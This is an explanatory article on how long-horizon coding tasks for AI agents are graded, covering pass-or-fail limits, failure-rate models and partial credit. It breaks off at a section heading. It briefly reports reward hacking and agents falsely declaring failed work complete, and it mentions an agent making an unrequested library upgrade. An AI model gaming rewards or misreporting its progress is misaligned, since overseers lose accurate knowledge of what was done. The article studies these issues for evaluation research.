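# Grading the Intermediate Steps of Long Coding Tasks, and What It Means for Measuring AI Progress

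## What is a long-horizon coding task, and what counts as an intermediate step?

A long-horizon coding task is a programming task that has many dependent steps and usually takes a skilled person hours or longer. Examples include porting a library to another language and building a web service from a written specification. AI agents now attempt tasks of this size. Evaluators commonly let the agent run until it stops and then test what it produced, which measures only the final result. Researchers have started to build graders for the intermediate steps as well. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, lists many such attempts and finds no shared standard for scoring them.

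METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate. This measure relies heavily on coding tasks, so a flaw in a coding grader can distort claims about how fast AI is improving. Even an accurate grade may not reflect useful work or support a claim about the pace of progress, so it helps to consider these three questions separately.

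"Long" refers to how long the task takes a human. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks that average more than 15,000 lines of code across 104 files. It puts the expert time at over 1,000 minutes each, or about 17 hours. The agents tested stopped after 9 to 30 minutes on average, and none completed more than 17% of the tasks.

In a long-horizon coding task, later steps depend on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues describe workflows in which the result of one step determines whether the next is feasible. Length alone would not make such work hard to grade, since a hundred unrelated small fixes also take days and a grader could simply count them.

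### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool request, for instance to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The main product is usually the code the agent has changed on the disk, rather than the final message.

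A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and everything it saw in return. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

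Long coding tasks produce long trajectories. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 46 tasks with a 90-minute limit. The average attempt took 239 rounds of the loop and 9.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Much of that total is repeated text, because each new query includes the history so far. Still, reading all 782 attempts by hand would be impractical, so the grading of steps has to be mostly automatic.

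### How a repository benchmark grades a change

The pattern for automatic grading comes largely from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

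The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, but it does not see the tests. When the agent stops, the benchmark runs two groups of tests on its version of the code, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Failing-to-passing tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in, so they check that the issue is gone. Passing-to-passing tests, also called regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the agent has not broken something else.

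One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The failing-to-passing test checks that kernS returns the right fraction for that string. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every test in both groups. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks.

This is outcome grading, in which only the final result of an attempt counts. Process grading evaluates the steps or intermediate states of the attempt. A typical SWE-bench task has little intermediate work to grade. The codebases average 438,000 lines, but the human fix touches only about 33 of them. Developers whom OpenAI hired to check the tasks estimated that 77.8% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

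The format is still in use, although OpenAI no longer recommends its best-known task sets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) rejected the company's own checked subset as contaminated, meaning that material from the tasks had leaked into training data, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on the successor rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Benchmarks of longer work still use the format's two groups of tests, as Feng and colleagues do for their 17-hour tasks.

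### From single lines to a whole library

In the talk *Coding Evals*, Jain (2025), an engineer at the code-editor company Cursor, describes how quickly coding tasks grew longer. Jain's first project, about four years earlier, had models write single lines for pandas, a Python library for tables of data, which is seconds of work. Later projects involved interview-style puzzles that take minutes, questions about a whole repository that take tens of minutes, and speeding up real software, which takes hours. The tasks in published benchmarks also grew longer. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 Python functions to fill in, and top models now score above 99% on it, according to the blog survey *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*.

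Jain's largest example is the translation of an entire codebase, Google's compression library Zopfli, from C into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. In the talk, Jain put the library at about 4,000 lines and hundreds of functions. The Rust version had to behave correctly on a million compression inputs, and the job took 12 hours, which Jain guessed newer models might cut to two. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the paper on this work, reports somewhat different figures: just over 3,000 lines without comments, 98 functions, about 15 hours and about $2,500. The researchers built a fixed pipeline around OpenAI's o1 models rather than letting an agent work freely on the code, and the pipeline graded intermediate steps from start to finish.

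It worked like this. The pipeline cut the C program into small units, mostly functions, and ordered them so that each came after the units it depends on. It ran the original program on 26 test inputs and recorded what went into and came out of each internal function. Then it took the functions one at a time. The model wrote several Rust candidates, the compiler weeded out the ones that did not compile, and the recorded inputs and outputs served as a test for the rest. A candidate that matched the original went into the new codebase. If none matched, the model received the error and tried again. (The researchers wrote the data structures by hand.)

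Shetty and colleagues also tried the translation without the per-function tests, keeping only the compiler as a filter. They got a Rust version of the library for under $100 that compiled but crashed on the input "Hello, World".

So the intermediate tests were useful, but they did not catch every error. When the researchers ran the finished translation from the full pipeline on the million inputs, some runs failed. They traced the fault to a single function, which had passed its own tests because those tests were not thorough enough. The model fixed it with a small local change, and the whole suite then passed.

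Jain concludes that end-to-end correctness is important but "only gives you, like, one bit of feedback", a single yes or no after half a day of work. For very long tasks, Jain also wants measures of intermediate correctness. Jain names two that suited the project, the fraction of the code translated and the fraction refactored (restructured without changing what it does).

The fraction of functions translated is an unusually good measure of progress on Zopfli, because the C original provides a list of 98 functions. But the version that crashed on "Hello, World" was a translation of the whole program, so simply counting translated functions would have scored it at 100%. The count becomes meaningful when it includes only functions that have passed a test. Most coding tasks come with no such list, and nobody can say in advance how many parts there are to tracking down a bug. The talk leaves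 open how to count progress on refactoring.

### Three meanings of "intermediate step"

Writers on this subject use "step" for at least three things, and a grader built for one of them may be useless for another.

An intermediate step can be a single action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running the tests. Anthropic's guide includes a sample grader for repairing a login flaw that requires the agent to read files in the authentication folder, edit a file and run the tests. The same guide warns that checks for a fixed sequence of actions are brittle, since agents regularly find valid approaches the designers did not anticipate. A single action is also hard to judge on its own. For example, opening the right file helps only if the agent uses what it finds there.

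An intermediate step can mean an intermediate state, which is the code and its environment at some point before the agent finishes. The Rust codebase with 40 of its 98 functions in place is an intermediate state. Many actions, such as reading a file, don't change the state.

An intermediate step can also mean a milestone, a stated intermediate goal with a way to check whether the agent has reached it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives a sequence for a software task: find the bug, change the data model, update the API (the interface that other programs use), and pass the integration tests. The paper defines each stage by an acceptance condition rather than a number of turns or tool calls, since an agent may make ten tool calls and achieve nothing. It also proposes starting agents from prepared checkpoints with the earlier stages already complete, to measure the chance of passing one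 stage without the effect of earlier failures.

Grading by milestones doesn't necessarily record how an agent worked through a task. The first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, by Li and colleagues, splits every task into subtasks and gives credit for each, but its grader runs only once, after the attempt is over, on whatever files and outputs are left. Feng and colleagues call their scores "step-level" but also compute them after the agent has finished or run out of time. With this kind of grading, an agent that steadily reached three of five milestones would get the same score as one that met all five after an hour and then broke two.

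To see how an agent progresses during a task, someone has to run the verifier, the program that decides whether the work is correct, while the agent is still working. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this every 30 minutes over three-hour runs. On the 47 tasks that come mostly from the benchmark's first version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its older GPT-5.6 Sol both had 0.53 of full credit after one hour. After three hours, Astra had 0.56 and Sol had 0.58. A gap of 0.02 on 47 tasks may well be noise, but the checkpoints show that Sol was still gaining when Astra had nearly levelled off, which the final scores alone would not show.

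Checking every half hour is coarse for the fastest models. Astra solved 36 tasks in this analysis, 27 of them within the first 30 minutes, so for most of its successes the first scheduled check came after the work was done. Periodic checks also show when the tests began to pass, but not how the agent got them to pass. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can reach a correct result by a fragile or poorly grounded route, and that a failed attempt can contain good evidence about where the process broke down. Graders need the trajectory to see either of these.

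### Grades for training and grades for measuring

Developers want to grade intermediate steps for two purposes, which place different demands on the grades. One is training, where the grade serves as a reward that encourages some behaviour. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes one such scheme. After each step that changes the code, it checks which of the task's tests now give the intended result and bases the reward on the change since the previous step. An edit that fixes two tests earns credit, but the agent loses that credit if its next edit breaks them again, so it gains nothing by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same test. Another reward depends on how many of the relevant files the agent has found and inspected.

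The reward for opening relevant files is a sensible way to guide training, where a model makes many attempts and looking in the right places probably helps more often than it hurts. It would be an odd measurement, though, because an agent that fixed the bug after opening one of the three relevant files would score lower than an agent that opened all three and fixed nothing.

When intermediate grades are used to measure progress, the same score should represent about the same progress for agents that work in quite different ways, and preferably for models released a year apart. Training on these grades carries a different risk, called reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without doing the work. But developers can check whether the reward was useful by testing how well the trained model completes whole tasks. A grade published as a measure of progress can be checked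 in a similar way only if the same attempts also have a trustworthy final result. Few agents finish the longest tasks, so there may be hardly any successes to compare the grades with.

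## Why is a single pass-or-fail grade not enough?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a task has n stages and the agent gets each one right with probability q, regardless of how it did on the others. The agent passes only if it gets every stage right, so its chance of passing is q^n. At q = 0.95, it completes a 20-stage task 36% of the time and a 100-stage task 0.6% of the time.

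In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent's chance of success falls to a chosen level s at a length of ln(s)/ln(q). The table applies both formulas to an agent that starts with a 10% error rate per stage and halves it three times.

| Success per stage | Passes a 20-stage task | Passes a 100-stage task | Stages at which the chance of passing is 50% |
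|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 |
| 98.75% | 78% | 28% | 55 |

Each row halves the error rate of the one above, which doubles the length of task the agent can manage. But on a benchmark of 100-stage tasks graded only pass or fail, the first halving would not show up in the score, while the third would raise it enough to look like a breakthrough.

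### How little a failure reveals

In information theory, if an agent passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail grade carries −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average. At p = 50% this is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no result can carry. At p = 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

If the grader also recorded the stage at which the agent first went wrong, the result would carry much more information. For the agent with 95% success per stage on a 100-stage task, it would carry about 5.7 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for pass-or-fail alone. The hard part is dividing the task into 100 stages and writing a check for each, which this calculation assumes somebody has already done.

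Low pass rates also make models hard to compare. On the 46 tasks set by Li and colleagues, ten of the 17 models completed none in full, though their partial scores differed. Some of those ties may be due to chance. If the tasks are random draws from a large pool, a model with a true pass rate of 2% will score zero about 39% of the time (0.98^46), and one with a true pass rate of 4% about 15% of the time. Although the second model has twice the true pass rate, it would beat the first in only about 59% of single runs of the benchmark.

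Running the benchmark again would help, but GPT-5.5 cost about $21 per task, or nearly $1,000 for one pass through all 46. Repetition also only averages out failures caused by luck. If the agent lacks an ability that a task requires, it will fail every time.

### Ord's half-life

How much of the failure on long tasks is luck? Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed a simple model in which luck at each step could explain most of it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated failure like radioactive decay. The agent runs a constant risk of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a human would need rather than the time the agent takes. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

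S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is q^n with minutes in place of stages, so nobody has to define the stages. A 60-minute task has the same predicted chance of success whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord took a good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

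The model also predicts how much the time horizon shrinks when a user needs a higher success rate. The horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. That is about a third of the 50% horizon for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

Ord compared the half-life model with METR's results on 170 tasks by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. The exponential curves fitted some agents better than METR's own curves and others worse. Ord judged the overall fit about equal, which is impressive because the exponential has one adjustable parameter and METR's curve has two, but left a formal statistical comparison to others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15.

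That is close, given how noisy the estimates are. But across models, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a constant risk of failure, it would be only about three times shorter, so agents fail short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a second parameter, k, for how the risk changes over time. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a k below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, with most near 0.6. Humans had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than the models' does.

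The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% mark but a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about 1.7 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about six seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times longer, so Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Better data would be hard to get, since METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

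### Some tasks are just harder

Inferring a falling risk from these curves is problematic because they pool many tasks, which may differ in difficulty per minute. Ord raised this in a footnote to the original paper.

Suppose the agent's risk of failure is constant within every task, but half the tasks of each length are easy (90% success per hour of human time) and half are hard (10%). The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, for an average of 41%. A single half-life of one hour would predict 25%. The risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

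METR's results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggest that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

If every task had the same half-life, GPT-5 would have had a 63% chance of success on the shortest of these tasks and a 40% chance on the longest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the runs were independent and had those odds, all six should agree on at most about 7% of tasks, but they agreed on about two-thirds.

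"Always" is a little strong for six runs, since an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass six times in a row about half the time. The number of tasks may also be small. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take humans one to four hours, according to the blog post *how to game the metr plot*. But the pattern holds across METR's larger data set of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of passing depended only on how long the task takes humans and the runs were independent.

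So the q^n model with a single q for every task is wrong, and luck at each step explains only part of the failure on long tasks. This strengthens the case for examining the steps within each attempt. An agent that fails the same task six times might have hit the same obstacle each time or gone wrong in six different places, and the pass-or-fail grades would be identical.

### Do the steps fail independently?

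The chance of getting a step right may depend on what surrounds it, even within one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's cannot show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk can produce the same curve. Zhao then used the agreement between repeated runs to distinguish falling risk from a mixture of tasks, and found no evidence of falling risk in METR's data. For some of the strongest models, the results pointed to rising risk.

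That reading also requires that the first steps of a long task be no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop in a similar test.

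In the formula, q got worse as n grew. These were two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so the effect may be a different size in coding agents. But long coding tasks also tend to come with more material to read, and that probably matters at least sometimes.

An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, looking up one number per turn in a list they were given. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, yet even the best one in this test fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did on later ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents than it did for older ones.

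The q^n formula assumes that every error is fatal, but a coding agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent gets 95% of stages right at first and fixes 80% of its errors. Its effective success rate per stage rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 100 stages from 0.6% to 37%. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed. A pass-or-fail grade gives no credit for this skill unless the agent repairs every error that matters.

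### The case for outcome grading

Outcome grading is still useful, since it gives too little information mainly when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. A result carries at least half a bit of information whenever the pass rate is between about 11% and 89%, so a benchmark can stay informative by including tasks of many lengths. METR does this, and the human completion times for tasks in its original suite spanned a factor of roughly 10,000.

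Outcome grading also lets the agent choose how to complete the task. METR reports that agents usually take fewer actions than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. Grading against a fixed checklist of steps could penalise such shortcuts.

Pass-or-fail grading also takes little human work. One METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and a program can score each one. People review only the runs flagged as possible reward hacking. Grading the intermediate steps adds the work of defining them for every task.

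The best argument for outcome grading is that users usually want the finished product. A data migration that gets 95 of 100 stages right may be worse than no migration at all, particularly if nobody knows which five went wrong. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the work is hard to check. With 100 independent stages and no repairs, reaching 98% overall requires a success rate of 99.98% per stage. An agent with a 95% success rate per stage would get an average of 95 stages right, but it would deliver a working result only about once in 170 attempts.

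## Why is unfinished code hard to grade automatically?

To credit that agent for its 95 good stages, a grader would have to recognise them while the program was still incomplete. Automatic grading relies mostly on tests, which programmers write for working programs. On half-finished code, the same tests can fail good work or pass bad work.

### Replacing a storage layer

In this invented example, an invoicing program keeps all its records in one large file, and an agent has to move them into a database. All 200 of the program's tests pass at the start. They check what users can do, such as creating an invoice, but not where the records are stored. The agent works in five stages.

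| Stage | What the agent does | Tests passing | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the database code, which nothing uses yet | 200 (100%) | Nothing has happened |
| 2 | Deletes the old storage code and starts changing everything that relied on it | 6 (3%) | The agent has wrecked the program |
| 3 | Moves customers and invoices to the database | 12 (6%) | Almost no progress |
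| 4 | Moves user accounts, so that logging in works again | 170 (85%) | Most of the work happened here |
| 5 | Converts the existing records and fixes the remaining bugs | 200 (100%) | The program is back where it started |

After stage 2 the program doesn't start, and the only tests that still pass are six that check self-contained functions, such as date formatting. Stage 3 is the largest piece of work, but nearly all the tests still fail after it because they begin by logging in, which doesn't work until stage 4.

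A second agent writes a careless patch that keeps using the old file and adds a few lines to copy each new record into a database the program never reads. At least 198 tests pass at every stage. Measured by the share of passing tests, the second agent scores higher than the first after stages 2, 3 and 4, and the finished versions tie.

Scoring the change at each stage doesn't help if these 200 tests are the only ones available. The first agent would get 0, −97, +3, +79 and +15 percentage points, which add up to zero, the same total as an agent that did nothing.

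The task needs another test that deletes the old file, restarts the program and looks for the existing records. The first agent's finished version passes this test and the second agent's fails. But both agents fail it after each of the first four stages, so the results don't distinguish their work at those stages.

A cautious engineer might keep all 200 tests passing throughout by moving one kind of record at a time and leaving the old code in place until the end. So a score of 100% after stage 3 might come from an agent that is halfway through, has taken a shortcut or has done nothing.

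A similar bias appears in real projects. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on repository tasks in which most tests guard behaviour that already works and only a few check the requested change. When the reward was the share of tests the finished patch passed, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive training signals, and the model's performance soon collapsed.

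### Many valid routes

After stage 2, the first agent's program doesn't start, while the cautious engineer's works normally, yet both may lead to a good result. A grader has no reference state to compare them with.

Even finished code has this problem to some extent. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a benchmark's tests are based on one human solution, they can depend on which functions that solution uses and how other code calls them. An agent that divides the program differently may fail the tests despite fixing the bug. The paper recommends testing behaviour that every correct solution must share. That is sensible for finished programs, but halfway through the work, attempts that would all end in correct solutions may share very little behaviour.

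Benchmark designers can limit the ways an agent can build a program by fixing some of the program's internal structure in advance. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of real code changes and tells them the signature (the name and inputs) of each function the tests expect. This prevents agents from failing just because they chose a different name, but it also makes some of the design decisions for them. If designers leave those decisions to the agent, they can test only the program's outward behaviour, which requires a program that runs.

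### Code that does not run

In compiled languages such as C and Rust, one error can stop the whole program from building. The tests then can't run, whether the program is missing a semicolon or half its code. Counting compiler errors isn't a reliable substitute, because fixing one error may let the compiler continue and find many more.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a failed build earns zero. That is reasonable because the grader runs only when the agent has declared a request finished or run out of time, but it would be a poor rule for grading every edit. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes a training method that scores individual steps only in attempts that compile. An agent that found the right bug but made a typing error that stopped the code compiling would get no step scores.

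### Tests that need missing parts

Code may also run and still fail every test, because each test uses several parts of the program at once. The first step of one task in Multi-step SWE is to write an interpreter for the programming language PHP, and the reference solution for that step is about 37,000 lines of C. The verifier runs PHP scripts and checks the results, so even to run a script that adds two numbers, the interpreter has to read the file, work out its structure, do the sum and print the answer. An agent could write three of those four parts well and still pass no tests. When it adds the last part, many tests might start to pass at once.

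Smaller tests for each part would show progress sooner. But someone would have to write them for functions the agent has not yet designed, which again means prescribing the agent's approach.

Xu and colleagues managed to grade unfinished code with ordinary tests. They saved the code whenever the agent ran tests of its own, then scored each saved version with the task's hidden tests. Tests that always passed or failed together on finished patches sometimes gave different results on these earlier versions, so the researchers averaged the results. Adding the intermediate scores to training raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 35.8% to 38.3%. On the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which involve more changes across several files, the rate rose only from 19.9% to 20.2%.

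### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Zeng and colleagues describe two attempts at the same task in which agents made the same mistake. Each agent upgraded Guice, a Java library, without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the program handled two web requests. One agent left the upgrade in place and failed. The other compared the program with the original, noticed the difference, undid the upgrade and passed.

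A grader examining the code right after the upgrade would have had to grade both attempts the same. Whether the mistake mattered depended on what the agent did next, so grading the code at that point partly means predicting how likely the agent is to finish.

Graders can't safely ignore early errors and assume that agents will fix them. In 52% of the failed steps in Multi-step SWE, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature.

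### The cost of checking

Suppose that each stage of a task adds a minute of tests. Running all the tests once at the end of n stages takes n minutes. Running all the tests so far after every stage takes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 minutes.

For 10 stages, that is 55 minutes instead of 10. For 100 stages, it is about 84 hours instead of 100 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies when a model grades an attempt by reading its record. The attempts Li and colleagues collected averaged 239 rounds. If the rounds are equally long, a model that rereads the whole record so far after each round reads about 120 times as much text as one that reads the record once at the end.

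A grader can check less often. Xu and colleagues scored an average of 2.35 extra versions of the code per attempt, which they could do on ordinary processors without running the model again. But with so few checks, each score covers a long stretch of work, and a mistake that the agent makes and repairs between two checks doesn't show up in the scores.

### The comparison with mathematics

Grading individual steps worked well in mathematics before researchers tried it on long coding tasks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions. Feedback on steps produced better results than feedback on final answers alone, and their model solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

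A reader can often check a line of mathematics against the lines before it. If one line reads 2x + 6 = 14 and the next reads x = 4, the reader can confirm the step without seeing the rest of the solution, and no later line can make it wrong. By contrast, deleting the old storage code is a sound step if the agent goes on to finish the replacement, but a serious mistake if it stops there. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that the correctness of an agent's single action is not clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from how attempts turn out.

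The contrast between mathematics and unfinished code is real but easy to exaggerate. A correct line of mathematics may be useless, such as one that adds 5 to both sides of an equation for no reason. Checking a solution written in ordinary language is not automatic either, which is why Lightman and colleagues needed so many human judgements. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, most step labels have come from human annotators or from letting a model continue the solution and seeing how it ends. The second method also judges a step by later results.

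Some programming work is more like mathematics. When Shetty and colleagues translated Zopfli from C to Rust, they could test each function against its C original before the rest of the Rust program existed. Compilers can also check that each function receives and returns the right type of data, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds its step checks from type declarations. Such a check would catch a storage function that returned text instead of a number, but not one that saved an invoice under the wrong customer.

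### Do early choices have delayed costs?

The careless patch in the storage example might cause no trouble until somebody needs a feature that depends on the database. A grader that stops before then will miss the problem. Several benchmarks test for such delayed problems by making agents build on their own earlier code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. Hidden tests check the program's outward behaviour.

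One problem asks for a tool that searches code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to handle only Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program can pass the first set of tests, but it will later have to rewrite much of its code, which it could have avoided by keeping the language-specific parts separate.

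None of the 15 models tested passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, counting only those where the earlier tests still passed. On the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had raised the top score only to 16.3%.

In the original experiment, agents passed the tests of core features at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of final ones, and the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. The agents' early choices may have hurt their later work, but the later checkpoints may also have been harder. Orlanski and colleagues always carried the agent's own code forward, so they had no attempts that started from clean code for comparison.

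Another measure, "structural erosion," is the share of the code's total weight that is in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. A function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines. Structural erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 existing Python repositories. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the repositories. In one attempt, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

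Erosion gave little early warning of later failures. Its correlation was −0.018 with passing the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost of the next checkpoint. The number of lines of code was a better predictor of both (−0.212 and 0.502). Instructions to write cleaner code cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. These results give graders little reason to mark an agent down for erosion alone, though the problems have only three to eight checkpoints, and messy code might do more harm over a longer period.

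Shastry and colleagues made the comparison with clean code. Their data set, SWE-STEPS, contains 168 tasks built from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, some of which depend on earlier ones. Agents attempted the same changes in three settings. In the first, they started each change from clean, human-written code. In the second, they kept their own code and conversation from one change to the next. In the third, they received all the requirements at once. The table shows how many of the 80 pull requests in a subset of 15 tasks the agents completed.

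| Model | Clean code each time | Own earlier code | All requirements at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT 5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | 30 |

All five models did worse on their own earlier code. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the two models that also attempted a larger subset of 276 pull requests showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 156 to 101.

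Bad design is only one possible reason. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro classify Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the second setting. In 20 of them, the agent had worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. One agent, asked to fix a function in pandas, saw leftover test output from a previous request and implemented that request again. Clean code would not necessarily prevent this kind of confusion about the assignment. Agents in this setting also had to keep the tests from earlier changes passing.

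Multi-step SWE has longer steps. It contains 574 requests across 69 tasks and allows two to four hours for each request. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Early failures could be causing later ones, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks, which can also distort METR's success curves, could produce a similar gap. For example, if agents passed 90% of steps in half the tasks and 10% in the rest, they would pass 82% of the steps that follow a pass and 18% of those that follow a failure, even if no step affected another. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two explanations by starting each step from a correct solution.

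There is fairly good evidence that agents do worse when they build on their own work. It is still unclear how much of the drop comes from poor design, and a grader would need to know that to score a design choice when the agent makes it.

### Length and kind of task

Longer tasks take more work to check repeatedly. They also allow more time for a bad design to cause problems and for an agent to fix its mistakes, so an early grade predicts the final result less reliably.

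The number of valid ways to complete a coding task depends on the kind of task. A program being translated into another language has an original to follow, while a request for a new program may leave nearly every internal decision open. The kind of task also affects whether the code runs partway through. Adding a separate feature need not disturb the rest of a program, but replacing its storage layer can stop everything from working, and a larger program may stay broken for longer.

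A long task can therefore be easier to grade midway than a short one. In Multi-step SWE's optimisation tasks, agents speed up a working library one group of functions at a time. The library's output must stay the same, except that two of the 18 tasks allow a small tolerance. Each task allows at least ten hours in total, and a grader can compare the library's output and speed with the original after each group. The first step of the PHP task allows at most four hours, but for much of that time there may be no interpreter that can run a test script.

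## How do partial-credit scores work, and what do they hide?

Designers of long benchmarks often avoid these problems by grading only after the agent has stopped. They choose milestones in advance, write a check for each one, and give the attempt a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. This score can show differences between agents that never complete a task, but it depends on which milestones the designers chose and how much each one counts.

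### A weighted average of milestones

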